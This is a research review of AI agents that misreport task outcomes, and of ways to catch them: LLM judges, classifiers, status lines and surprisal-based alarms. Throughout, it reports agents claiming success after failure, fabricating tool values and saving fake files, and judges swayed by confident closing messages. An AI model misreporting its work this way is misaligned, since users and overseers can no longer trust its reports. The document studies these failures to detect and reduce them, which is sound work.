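A browser agent running on Llama 3.3 70B had to log in to a website. It entered the username and password, clicked the login button, and saw a "Logout" link appear. It correctly took the link as proof that the login had worked, but then clicked it. The page showed a "Login" link again, and the agent's final message cited that link as evidence of a successful login. The agent had fitted what it saw to the result it expected. It described the link accurately, so this doesn't look like concealment.

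Agents may also claim success without judging the outcome. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) reports that agents controlling simulated robots often claimed success without making any progress. They may have misjudged the state of the task or reported success just to end the run, and it isn't possible to tell which from their behaviour. Agents also failed to report real successes. Those running on InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes, but in 201 of them they never reported it and mostly kept moving around.

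Where Qwen3-Max-Thinking falsely reported success, Advani found long passages of reasoning that argued the requested action should have worked, but no check of whether it had. An agent like this misreports the outcome because it hasn't checked for failure, rather than to hide a failure from the user.

A false report can also mislead the agent later. In *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026), a simulated household robot had to swap a mug and a cube. A heavily compressed version of DeepSeek V3.1 succeeded in 75.5% of 306 attempts but reported success every time, so about 75 reports were false. The system saved each report to a memory that the agent could search in later tasks, and a false report in that memory can outweigh a correct observation.

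### Judges that read the closing message

Companies that run many agents often have another language model read each transcript and judge whether the agent completed the task. Advani tested five judge models on about 200 tau2-bench runs, roughly half of them false successes and half real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest AUROC, 0.640, while GPT-4o with the plain prompt scored 0.488, no better than guessing. Adding the full task specification, which the agent hadn't seen, to the prompt didn't improve Sonnet's score (0.632).

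Advani's explanation is that judges treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges scored runs that ended in a claim of completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness than runs that ended in an admission of failure. Such a judge therefore rates an agent that admits failure lower than one that failed just as badly but claims success.

The closing message can't be the whole problem, however, because removing it raised Sonnet's score only from 0.576 to 0.640 and lowered DeepSeek-R1's from 0.573 to 0.551. The judges also seem to have trouble telling from a transcript whether the agent did what the task required.

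Advani reports that judges also fail on AppWorld, with a best AUROC of 0.537, but the test can't support that conclusion. The judge had to say whether the agent had completed the task, and all 200 runs were failures, half with a claim of success and half with an admission of failure. A perfect judge would therefore answer "no" every time and score about 0.5.

Much simpler classifiers did better than the judges on tau2-bench. Advani trained them on word frequencies in runs already labeled as false or real successes, and they reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 on unfamiliar tasks. The classifiers treated phrases like "has been successfully" as evidence of a false success, while the judges treated them as evidence of a real one. But the classifiers depend on familiar vocabulary, and their AUROC fell to about 0.7 or below when they were trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the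 reverse.

The paper's most striking comparison is misleading. When each method flags 10% of runs for review, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge catches 13%. But the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and nearly half of the judge's. Flagging 10% of a set like the judge's can catch at most a little over a fifth of its false successes. The AUROCs are a fairer comparison because they don't depend on how common false successes are.

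### When the tool returns "ok" with nothing usable

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied what agents do after a tool fails to supply an answer. They wrote 1,024 questions about fictional internal systems, each asking for a value that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a particular account. The software forced the agent to call the tool and always returned something unusable, so retrying didn't help. The main analysis covers the 688 questions that the tool was described as able to answer, and the main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

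A larger Gemini model sorted the answers into honest reports of the failure, refusals that gave a false reason, values with a warning attached, and fabrications. The dishonest rate is

DR = (F + U) / N

where F is the number of fabrications, U is the number of refusals with a false reason (such as a privacy policy that doesn't exist), and N is the number of trials. The table shows the rate when the prompt told the agent to base its answer on the value the tool returned. Each row covers 86 questions.

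| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 0.0% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Garbled characters in place of the value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| A response without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |

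The 45.3% rate is for the worst kind of failure. The average is 18.8% across the six kinds with an "ok" status and 14.1% across all eight. Agents did worst when something else appeared where the value should have been, and best when the value was visibly missing.

These failures are easier to notice than the switch to cents, because most of the responses contain nothing that could be mistaken for an account balance. An agent that reads the responses has enough evidence to report a problem.

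### When the failure is plain

In other experiments, agents often didn't report failures even when the tool returned an error message, contrary to what the two zeros in the table suggest. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, asked agents questions about an attached file and disabled the tools for reading it, so that every attempt returned an error message. On average, the 11 models didn't report the problem in 62.5% of cases, with a range from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2.

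Some of these agents had clearly seen the failure. In one log, the agent's own code printed "Dose found: None", but the agent still reported a specific dose with a plausible explanation. When asked to download a document that didn't exist, agents in an average of 45% of cases wrote a fake one and saved it under the requested name, with no hint that it was synthetic. GPT-5 never saved a fake file without labelling it as synthetic.

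The difference from Sethi and colleagues' result probably has several causes. Sethi and colleagues asked about fictional records, so their agents could not find the answers elsewhere. Guo and colleagues' agents could search the web or use their general knowledge, then present the answer as if it came from the file.

Many of the file questions also required answers in a strict format, such as one option from a list, which left no room to mention a broken tool. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement, the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus, from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5, and from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi K2. The format therefore explains much, but not all, of the problem in these models.

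In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) did not let the agent choose its tools or sources. They gave each model a user's request and a fixed record of a failed tool call, such as a crashed test program, and asked only for the final response. They wrote 100 such tasks, 20 for each of five kinds of request, and people scored all the responses.

In the first three models tested, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron Super 3, the rate of false reports of success reached 85.0% when the request forced a choice between set answers. The rate was also high when the user asked the model to conceal the failure, but it was close to zero when the request was neutral, was urgent or mentioned an expected answer. Each kind of request had its own tasks, so the wording may not be the only cause of these differences. Still, recent models usually seem to report a failure they can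 see unless the request makes that awkward or asks them not to.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepEval*, found that circumstances had a similar effect on agents that use tools. They gave nine recent models pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the prompt contained an inducement to misreport, such as a reward for a complete submission or a hint that nobody would check. Tools that failed returned an explicit error. With the neutral prompt, the share of tool-use runs with a deceptive report ranged from 2.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 23.75% (DeepSeek V4-Pro). With the inducement, it ranged from 27.1% (GLM 5.3 Flash) to 80.6% (DeepSeek V4-Pro). These are shares of all runs in these tasks, including runs with no broken tool.

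Claude Fable 5 judged these reports and agreed with human annotators on 97% of a sample of 100. Its task was easier than that of the judges Advani tested, because it only had to compare each report with facts stated in the task materials.

In longer tasks, the agent received new facts partway through and had to correct its earlier records or decisions. With neutral prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported in 1.5% of these runs and Claude Opus 5 in 58.3%. Both are strong recent models, so general ability doesn't seem to determine whether an agent will correct its own account.

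### Giving failure a place in the report

If agents misreport failures partly because the expected answer has no room for them, giving agents a place to report failure should help. Sethi and colleagues told the agent to write a status line, either OK or FAILED, before its answer. Dishonest answers fell from 97 of 688 questions (14.1%) to 6 (0.87%). When the agent was instead told to verify the tool's output, without being given an alternative to answering, the rate fell only to 6.5%.

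They conclude that agents lacked a named state for failure. But the new instruction also listed what counts as a failure, including nulls, unreadable text and redacted placeholders, so it may have worked partly by helping the model recognise the very responses used in the test. It helped less when they added it to the prompts of existing agent frameworks. With the prompt from smolagents, for example, the rate fell from 12.1% to 5.8%.

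Zhu and colleagues tested a longer form with fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action. The table compares the false-success rates with a plain prompt, with a general instruction not to make unsupported claims, and with the form.

| Model | Plain prompt | General instruction | Four fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
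| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 29.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
| All six | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |

The general instruction was enough for some models, but Nemotron and Ministral mostly didn't follow it. The form worked for all six models, and annotators rated 98.8% of the responses as useful, compared with 74.9% under the plain prompt. The form changed the wording, rules and layout at once, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

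Every tool call in both experiments failed, so an agent that always reported failure would get a perfect score for honesty. Neither experiment can show whether a status line would lead agents to reject good results, which is a concern because Kraishan's agents often raised false alarms.

An agent also can't use a status line to report a failure it hasn't noticed. After the switch to cents, the accounts agent would see "ok" from the payment tool and write OK in its own report. The form helps an agent that has evidence of a failure but lacks a good way to report it.

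In *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026), the agent reviews its work only when a linear probe detects a risk of a false report. This cut false reports by an average of 40.6% on three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and the probe's AUROC was on average 0.086 higher than the best model judge's. But all the false reports in the data came from tasks with restricted tools or missing files, while many of the accurate ones came from tasks where everything worked. The probe may therefore have partly learned to recognise a broken environment.

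### Whether "dishonest" is the right word

The accounts agent might ask for a balance and get back "[REDACTED]" with the status "ok". If it replies that the balance is $4,182.30, it has invented a figure, which it could have avoided without an error message because the response contains no number. If it replies that the balance is [REDACTED], the answer is useless, but it repeats what the tool returned and the user can see that something is wrong. Sethi and colleagues count both replies as fabrication and therefore as dishonest. The highest fabrication rates in their experiment came from redacted and garbled values, which the agent could repeat, so harmless repetition may account for part of the 45.3%.

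Other answers in the same category look like mistakes. An agent that reads a missing value as zero, or an outdated balance as the current one, has misread the evidence. The error may harm the user as much as a lie would, but telling the agent to be honest would do little to fix it, because the agent isn't concealing anything.

Researchers also give different names to the same measurement. Guo and colleagues define "upward deception" as

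Φ(report) > Φ(run)

where Φ is 1 if the report, or the record of the run, indicates that the agent completed the task, and 0 if it doesn't. Xu, Song and colleagues use essentially the same inequality but call it "completion unfaithfulness", because a mismatch between a report and a run doesn't prove an intention to deceive. Theirs is the better name, since the formula makes no reference to what the agent had noticed.

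Xu, Yu and colleagues count behaviour as deception only if it serves a goal, and they made sure that the agent had received the relevant facts. The agent therefore didn't lack the evidence, but it may have misread it. A change in behaviour when the prompt offers a reward is better evidence of a motive than a single false report, because the evidence of failure is the same with and without the reward.

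The word "dishonest" fits best when the agent has stated the failure itself and then reports the opposite, as in the case of the missing dose. "Unsupported" is more accurate when no tool signalled a failure and the agent never mentioned one. Forced choices fall between the two. An agent that must reply with a single letter and picks B without having read the file is following the user's format, which gives it no way to say that B is a guess.

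## Whether the surprisal of observations can signal a change

A status line only helps an agent that has noticed a failure, but an alarm based on surprisal wouldn't need the agent to write anything. A language model assigns a probability to every token it reads, including those in observations, so the harness could calculate how unexpected each observation was and interrupt the agent when one was far more unexpected than usual. Would such an alarm go off when the payment tool switches to cents?

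### Scoring an observation

The agent's model has to process each observation before it chooses the next action, and at every position it computes a probability for each possible next token. The harness would look up the probability of the token that actually came next, then average the surprisals over the n tokens of the observation o:

S̄(o) = −(1/n) Σₜ log₂ p(xₜ | all the text before xₜ)

From earlier runs, the harness would know the tool's usual score μ and how much it normally varies, σ. It would raise an alarm when

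|S̄(o) − μ| / σ > c

where c is a threshold such as 3. A very low score can also be a warning, for example if a tool that normally returns varied records starts to return the same empty result every time.

*ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the usual level of surprisal. When Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters read the terminal output from another model's runs, their average surprisal was 0.24 to 0.46 nats per token, or about 0.35 to 0.66 bits. This corresponds to giving the actual next token a probability of 63% to 79%.

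Alarms of this kind already exist outside agents. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) scores each entry in a computer's logs given the entries before it, and treats an entry above a threshold as part of an attack. *Good Enough to Learn* (2025) does something similar for vehicle logs, but counts only consecutive readings past the threshold. Both train a model on logs of the kind it will monitor, but an agent's model may never have seen the payment tool.

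### One payment, scored

Suppose that after a payment the model gives "ok" a probability of 0.98 and "error" 0.02. A transaction number of 16 hexadecimal digits follows, and the model assigns equal probability to all 16 possible values of each digit.

Later, the agent reads the balance. For simplicity, only the three digits after the comma count, and they form a single token. If the model has kept track of the payments, it gives "750" a probability of 0.9 and each of 100 other values, including "997", a probability of 0.001. If it hasn't, it gives each of the 1,000 possible values a probability of 0.001.

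The model's entropy just before a token measures how uncertain it was:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v), over all possible tokens v

This is the average surprisal there would be if the model's probabilities were correct. The excess is the actual surprisal minus this average, so it is positive when the token was more surprising than expected under those probabilities. All figures in the table are in bits.

| Observation | Surprisal | Entropy | Excess |
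|---|---|---|---|
| "ok", and $250 has moved | 0.03 | 0.14 | −0.11 |
| "ok", and $2.50 has moved | 0.03 | 0.14 | −0.11 |
| "error" | 5.64 | 0.14 | 5.50 |
| Transaction number (total) | 64.00 | 64.00 | 0.00 |
| "997", when the model expected "750" | 9.97 | 1.13 | 8.83 |
| "997", when the model had no expectation | 9.97 | 9.97 | 0.00 |

Without subtracting the entropy, the transaction number would set off a false alarm, since even its average surprisal of 4 bits per token is several times the level that Shrivastava and colleagues measured. The subtraction prevents this because the model was as uncertain about the number as it should have been. Using a separate usual level for each part of a tool's output would also work here, since every payment returns a number of this kind.

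The correction does not help detect the wrong "ok". The model reads the same text in the same context whether $250 or $2.50 has moved, so any score based only on that text and context must be the same in both cases.

The two balance rows have the same surprisal but very different excesses, so the correction can distinguish a contradiction from ignorance. This works only if the model has done the subtraction and predicts 9,750.00. A model that reads balances without tracking them would produce no alarm.

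The correction also leaves some false alarms. As Katz notes, a model divides its probability among different ways of writing the same answer. If the tool starts returning "OK" in capitals, and the model had given that spelling a probability of 0.001, the excess is nearly 10 bits even though nothing important has changed.

### From a high score to a changed rule

Averaging can hide a contradiction in a long observation. If "997" appears in a 200-token account statement whose other tokens average 0.5 bits, it raises the average only to 0.55 bits. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) reports a related problem in agents that learn a predictive model of their surroundings. Most changes raised the average prediction error, but some were indistinguishable from noise, and local changes tended to produce isolated errors. The harness could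 use the highest excess in the observation instead of the average, but this would cause more false alarms. Waiting for several high readings in a row, as the vehicle system does, would miss the contradiction in the account statement because only one token is surprising.

The alarm also has to distinguish a changed rule from bad luck. In the puzzles of *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), the default tool works 80% of the time under the normal rule and never under the changed one. If ν is the initial probability that the rule has changed, and failures under the normal rule are independent, then after k failures in a row

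P(changed | k failures) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2ᵏ)

For ν = 0.05, the probability of a change is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. A single failure has a surprisal of only 2.3 bits under the normal rule, so an alarm should add up the evidence from several observations. But the earlier failures remain in the context, where they probably make the next one less surprising to a language model, so the surprisal could fall just as the evidence for a change becomes strong.

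In AutumnBench, Warrier and colleagues define the moment of change as the first observation that would have been impossible under the old rules. A language model knows the old rules only roughly and never gives a possible token a probability of exactly zero, so the harness has to use a surprisal threshold instead of a strict test for impossibility.

Some changes do not appear in the text the agent reads. *GLOVE* (2026) describes a version of WebShop in which "warm color" first means yellow and later means red. The instructions and interface stay the same, and only the reward reveals the new meaning. An alarm based on the surprisal of the shop's pages would miss the change unless the harness also gave the agent its reward as text.

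Even when an alarm is correct, the prediction error that triggered it doesn't show what caused the error or how much it matters. A more informative trigger needs explicit hypotheses. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), the software keeps a probability for each skill that a teammate might be using. When the teammate's behaviour becomes unlikely under the current estimate, the software calls the language model to make a new plan and gives it the skill that now seems most probable. An accounts agent could likewise keep probabilities for "amounts in dollars" and "amounts in cents", but somebody would have to include cents as a hypothesis beforehand.

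When a surprising observation sets off an alarm, the agent should check whether something has changed before it changes its rule. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) reports that people tend to switch after rare outcomes even when switching makes little sense. In one game, people who had chosen option A were more likely to try B after seeing B produce a rare loss of 10 points than after seeing its usual gain (58% against 48%). The language models tested didn't do this and mostly chose whichever option had just produced the best outcome. An alarm that forced a switch after every surprise would introduce a human error that these models didn't show.

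### The nearest direct test

In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing the idea. They used Qwen3-8B to score tool returns in the retail tasks of tau2-bench. In each of 53 tasks, they altered the result of one customer order lookup by replacing it with an error message, changing the payment method to one that didn't belong to the customer, or changing the order's status to another valid one. The payment and status changes weren't possible in every task.

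They scored each return twice, once with only the tool's description as context (S₀) and once with the whole conversation as well (S₁):

G = S₁ − S₀

Like the entropy correction, this subtraction adjusts for text that is hard to predict in any context. G is normally negative because the conversation helps the model predict the return. A contradiction should bring G closer to zero. The table shows how often each score was higher than it was for the correct return in the same task.

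| Replacement | S₀ higher | G higher |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 53 of 53 | 45 of 53 |
| Wrong payment method | 18 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong order status | 25 of 46 | 26 of 46 |

The error message stood out every time, but an agent hardly needs surprisal to notice an error message. The wrong payment method raised G in 30 of the 31 tasks where the correct one had already appeared in the conversation, and in none of the six where it hadn't. Detection of the wrong status was no better than chance.

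The accounts agent's balance falls between these cases. Unless the agent wrote down 9,750.00 as a prediction, the figure doesn't appear in the context and the model has to calculate it. Xu and colleagues didn't test a case like this.

The wrong status, the fault with the weakest score, was also the most dangerous. Xu and colleagues checked whether each replacement changed the model's most probable action, either immediately or later in the task. The error message did so 28 times, and in 16 of these the new action was to reread the order or another record. The wrong status did so 15 times. The new action was never to reread a record, and in nine cases it was one that modifies data.

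An error message also raised G on the next tool return, even though that return was correct and identical in every version. The increase appeared in all 51 tasks that had a next return, with a median of 0.085 nats per token. An alarm that monitors G continuously might therefore go off again on a correct result.

The experiment doesn't show that an alarm would work in practice. Xu and colleagues compared each faulty return with the correct return from the same moment, which a deployed harness wouldn't have. They didn't set a threshold or measure false alarms. The fault affected one return while the tool and the database stayed the same, so there was no lasting change to detect. Nobody seems to have published a test of observation surprisal as a running alarm for changed rules or tools.

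The tasks in *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) would suit such a test. They are terminal tasks modified by changing the available resources, interfaces, constraints or command behavior. Agents often came across evidence of the change but failed to diagnose it, so an alarm could help. A researcher could score every observation in the original and modified tasks, then measure how soon the alarm follows the first evidence and how often it goes off when nothing has changed. Even if only 1% of normal observations trigger a false alarm, each independently, about 40% of unchanged runs with 50 observations will contain at least one.

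### Surprise inside the model

Software might not need to calculate surprisal if the model already represents it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for such a representation in Llama-3.1-70B. They grouped the model's activations by the surprisal of the token it had just read and averaged each group. The averages lay along a curve in order of surprisal, so the activations contained information about how surprising the token was.

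They then changed the activations to test whether this signal had any effect. Pushing the activations towards the averages for surprising tokens made the model less certain about the next token, and pushing them in the opposite direction made it more certain. The signal therefore influences what the model does next. A successful probe for failed actions doesn't establish on its own that the signal it detects has such an influence.

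The change in uncertainty followed roughly a straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

H and H′ are the entropies of the model's predictions before and after it reads the token, S is the token's surprisal, and a and β are fitted constants. The fraction on the right is the excess from the payment example divided by the entropy. This ratio would have a drawback as an alarm score because it becomes very large when the model was nearly certain. In the payment example, "error" would score 39 and the contradictory balance about 8, although the balance has the larger excess.

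The model didn't seem to use this signal when it answered questions about itself. G. and Lindsey sometimes wrote the first words of its answer for it, then asked it whether anyone had done so. It could often tell, but they could reverse its answer by copying activations between prompts. Copying only the part associated with surprise and entropy had no effect, while copying everything else had the full effect. A model might therefore become less certain after seeing an odd balance without having access to that change when it writes about the payment.

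Their experiments used simple chats, and they say they don't know how these signals behave when tool output alternates with the model's own text. The directions that carried the information in text the model had written were almost unrelated to those in text it hadn't, so a detector fitted to the model's own writing could fail on observations.

The model's uncertainty about its next action isn't a reliable substitute either. Xu and colleagues found 22 tasks in which Qwen3-8B was at least somewhat uncertain what to do after a correct return. In 15 of them, that uncertainty almost disappeared after an error message, probably because the obvious response was to look the order up again.

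### A word swapped in mid-sentence

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) compared internal signs of surprise with what models write. While a model answered a simple factual question, the benchmark replaced every "the" in its answer with an unrelated word, such as "canoe", and let the model continue from the altered text. The test covered 19 open models with about 2 to 72 billion parameters.

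In all 19 models, average surprisal was higher in the eight tokens after a swap than in a normal answer to the same question, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote. Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of answers contained a remark that a word was out of place, but fewer than 0.1% overall contained a statement that a word had been replaced. Most answers became incoherent or repetitive, or kept returning to the odd word.

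The models whose surprisal rose most were not the ones that commented most often. gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise (0.54 nats) and remarked on the word in 13% of its answers. Qwen2.5-14B remarked on it in 46%, though its surprisal rose by only 0.18 nats. When models did comment, they usually gave an innocent explanation, such as a typing error or a joke of their own.

The rise in surprisal is weaker evidence than it appears. Cetoli compared the tokens after a swap with the average for a whole normal answer, but the words after "the" may be harder to predict than average even without a swap. Comparing them with the tokens after an unaltered "the" would remove this problem. The measurement also excludes the swapped word itself, so it reflects the model's uncertainty about how to continue more than its surprise at the word.

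The 0.1% figure also reflects a very high standard. A model has little reason to suspect that software is replacing its words, and a typing error is a reasonable guess. The share of answers that remarked on the odd word is a better measure of noticing. Many models still show a large gap on that measure, but the test uses text the model appears to have written itself, and the results may differ for text that a tool returns.

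### Training models to predict observations

Surprisal is only useful if the model predicts normal observations well, and the usual way of training agents can damage this ability. When developers fine-tune a model on records of successful runs, they normally train it to reproduce the agent's actions and use the observations only as context. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to predict both:

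L = −(Σ_actions log p + λ Σ_observations log p) / (A + λO)

A and O are the numbers of action and observation tokens. Setting λ to 0 gives the usual method, and setting it to 1 gives both kinds of token equal weight. The data consisted of 50,000 runs in a terminal, and about 45% of the tokens were observations.

Models given the usual training predicted observations worse than they had before any fine-tuning, while models trained with the combined method predicted them better. The improvement extended to error messages and other text that varies from task to task, but it was largest for the fixed words that introduce every terminal output, and predicting those words better is not evidence that the agent understands its environment.

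Predicting observations also had some effect on how many tasks the agents solved. After Zhang and colleagues gave all the models the same reinforcement learning, the smaller model solved 7.2% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks at the first attempt with the combined method and 5.6% with the usual one. The larger model did slightly worse with the combined method at the first attempt (11.0% against 12.3%) but better over 16 attempts (27.0% against 23.6%).

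Shrivastava and colleagues trained the model to predict observations during reinforcement learning. This lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average surprisal from 0.29 to 0.07 nats per token on tasks similar to its training tasks, and from 0.46 to 0.32 on a less familiar set. Ordinary reinforcement learning hardly changed average surprisal.

A lower usual level of surprisal should make a contradiction easier to detect. A token with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 nats to the total, which in a 50-token observation would raise the average from 0.29 to 0.42 nats before this training and from 0.07 to 0.21 after it. The improvement depends on how much normal scores vary and whether the model still assigns the contradictory token a low probability, neither of which the two studies measured.

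Training could also make failures less surprising. Shrivastava and colleagues excluded the harness's standard warnings from the prediction task because the model memorised them within about 60 steps. Once a model has memorised a warning, only the first few tokens can be surprising, so the average surprisal over the whole message may barely rise. When the researchers gave prediction too much weight, some agents fell into runs whose output was easy to predict but useless, and such runs would rarely trigger an alarm based on surprisal.

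### Access to token probabilities

All of these measurements used open models, which researchers can run on their own machines. An observation is part of a model's input, so calculating its surprisal requires the probabilities the model assigns to input text. A developer who rents a model can't do this through an interface that returns only text or gives probabilities only for the model's output.

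The entropy correction also needs the probabilities of all the tokens that could have come next. Cetoli's software returned only the 20 most likely candidates at each step, so he estimated the entropy from those, which limits the estimate to 4.3 bits. For the model that assigned equal probability to 1,000 balances, the corrected score would be at least 5.6 bits instead of zero, and the harness would raise an alarm even though the model had not predicted any particular balance.

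A developer could instead have a second, open model read the same context and score the observations. Shrivastava and colleagues did this in their research, using smaller Qwen3 models to score runs of Qwen3-32B. Running a second model costs extra, though, and the score then measures surprisal under that model, not under the agent. If the second model is too weak to work out that the balance should be 9,750.00, it won't assign high surprisal to 9,997.50, even if the agent would.

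## Whether stating an expected outcome before acting helps

Surprisal can reveal a contradictory balance only if the model has already worked out what the balance should be. A developer can require the agent to do that work in writing. For each payment, the accounts agent would then follow four steps:

1. Write down the expected observation: "After this call, the balance should be 9,750.00."
2. Make the payment and read the balance.
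3. Compare the two figures.
4. If they differ, stop paying, find the belief that produced the wrong prediction, and revise it.

The balance comes back as 9,997.50, so the context now contains both the predicted and the actual balance. The agent only has to compare two numbers, which ordinary software can do for it. Without the prediction, it would have to recall the opening balance, subtract the payment and notice that the result didn't match, probably while checking whether it could afford the next invoice. The prediction also gives the agent a reason to read the balance at all. It matters that the prediction comes first, because an agent that has already seen 9,997.50 can easily find a reason to have expected it.

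### Predictions that can't fail

A prediction is useful only if it would probably come out wrong when the belief behind it is wrong. "The payment should go through" fits almost any result. "The tool should return ok" is precise but no better, because the tool returns "ok" whichever unit it uses. The strength of an observation as evidence depends on the ratio

P(observation | dollars) / P(observation | cents)

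The ratio is 1 for "ok", so the agent learns nothing about the unit. A balance of 9,997.50 gives a ratio close to zero, which is strong evidence that the unit is not dollars.

An agent can also make a precise prediction while misunderstanding the environment. If the bank takes a day to settle payments, a correct payment leaves the balance at 10,000.00 and the prediction fails although nothing is wrong. After a few such false alarms, the agent's developer may well turn the check off.

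An agent can keep a false assumption even after a good prediction fails. The prediction of 9,750.00 depends on several assumptions: the account held $10,000, the tool counts in dollars, payments settle at once, and nobody else used the account. The mismatch shows that at least one of them is false, but not which one. The agent can therefore keep assuming that the tool counts in dollars and decide instead that the payment is pending. It should test that explanation with a new prediction. The list of transactions should show $250 if the payment is pending, and $2.50 if the tool counts in cents.

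### How well models predict the next state

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately seven models predict the effects of tool calls. It used 400 calls from 167 simulated systems, such as one for managing investment funds. For each call, the models received the system's current state and the code that carries out the call, and predicted the tool's reply and the changes to the state. The study compared these predictions with the results of running the code. The models answered without extended reasoning.

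For the 100 calls that changed nothing, every model predicted the state correctly at least 99% of the time, but a model that always answered "no change" would have scored 100%. The table covers the other 300 calls.

| Model | Reply correct | New state correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.3% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.7% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72.7% | 22.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 21.3% | 22.7% |
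| GLM-5 | 81.7% | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.7% | 10.0% |

The low reply scores of Claude and MiniMax seem to come mainly from formatting, since both often gave the tool's message without the structure around it. The state scores are low for every model. When a call made one change, the models predicted the new state correctly 36% to 72% of the time, but when it made five, none did so more than 4% of the time. Six of the seven models did better with 7 to 12 changes than with 3 to 6, however, because large updates often repeat one simple change many times.

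The models were much better at predicting replies than states. When a call made three or more changes and the predicted state was wrong, four of the models had still predicted the reply exactly in 50% to 64% of cases. Similarly, an agent that predicts "ok" and receives "ok" learns nothing about the balance from the match.

These scores probably understate how well an agent could predict a single figure that matters to its task. A prediction counted as correct only if the entire state matched, and some states included values, such as clock times, that no model could have predicted. On the other hand, the models had the tool's code, which the accounts agent doesn't.

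If the agent predicts poorly, false alarms would far outnumber real faults and make the check nearly useless, as they would at the rates Kraishan measured. Suppose one call in 100 has a fault and every fault causes a mismatch. If the agent predicts entire states and is right 22.7% of the time, only about 1.3% of the mismatches come from real faults. If it predicts a single balance and is right 99% of the time, about half do. The agent should therefore make few predictions, and only about things it can calculate.

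### Writing the expectation as a program

An agent can also write its expectations as code. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a harness in which the agent describes an unfamiliar environment as a program, P:

(ôₜ₊₁, zₜ₊₁) = P(zₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

As before, o is an observation, a is an action and ô is a predicted observation. The new term, z, is whatever the program has to remember. The agent decides when to carry out each of four operations:

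- *Hypothesise*: the agent writes or edits the program.
- *Certify*: the harness replays all the recorded actions through the program and lists every wrong prediction. The program passes only if the list is empty.
- *Plan*: the harness searches inside the program for actions that reach a target the agent has set, without using any real actions.
- *Act*: the harness carries out the plan one action at a time and compares each observation with the prediction. If they agree, it continues without consulting the model. At the first mismatch, it discards the rest of the plan and shows the agent what happened.

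This design addresses some weaknesses of written predictions. The program has to output a specific observation, so the prediction can't be vague. The harness compares the prediction with the result, so the model can't overlook a mismatch or explain it away before the plan stops. Certification also catches revisions that explain the latest surprise but contradict earlier observations.

In one published run, for example, GPT-6 Astra had to discover which strings of letters a game accepted. After the game accepted "a", the agent wrote a program that accepted strings ending in "a". The game rejected "ba", so the agent changed the rule to strings that start and end with "a". The game then accepted "ac", which contradicted that rule too. The agent's third rule, strings with more a's than b's, fitted all 12 of its test strings, and the agent then classified eight new strings correctly.

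Zeng and colleagues tested the harness on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of visual games with hidden rules. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how efficiently it does so. The credit for a completed level is

min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the agent took. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels have more weight, and the maximum score is 100%. The table compares Schema with the models' usual coding harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, in which they could also write notes and run code.

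| Model | Coding harness | Schema | Games won with Schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% | 22 |

The gains were also large in DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra won an average of 19.3 of the 21 public games with Schema and 8.7 with a basic harness. At maximum effort, the difference was much smaller (20.3 against 18.0). In MazeBench, a maze of 256 rooms, the same model had collected 30 gems after 20,673 actions with Schema, compared with 23 in Codex, but each figure comes from a single run.

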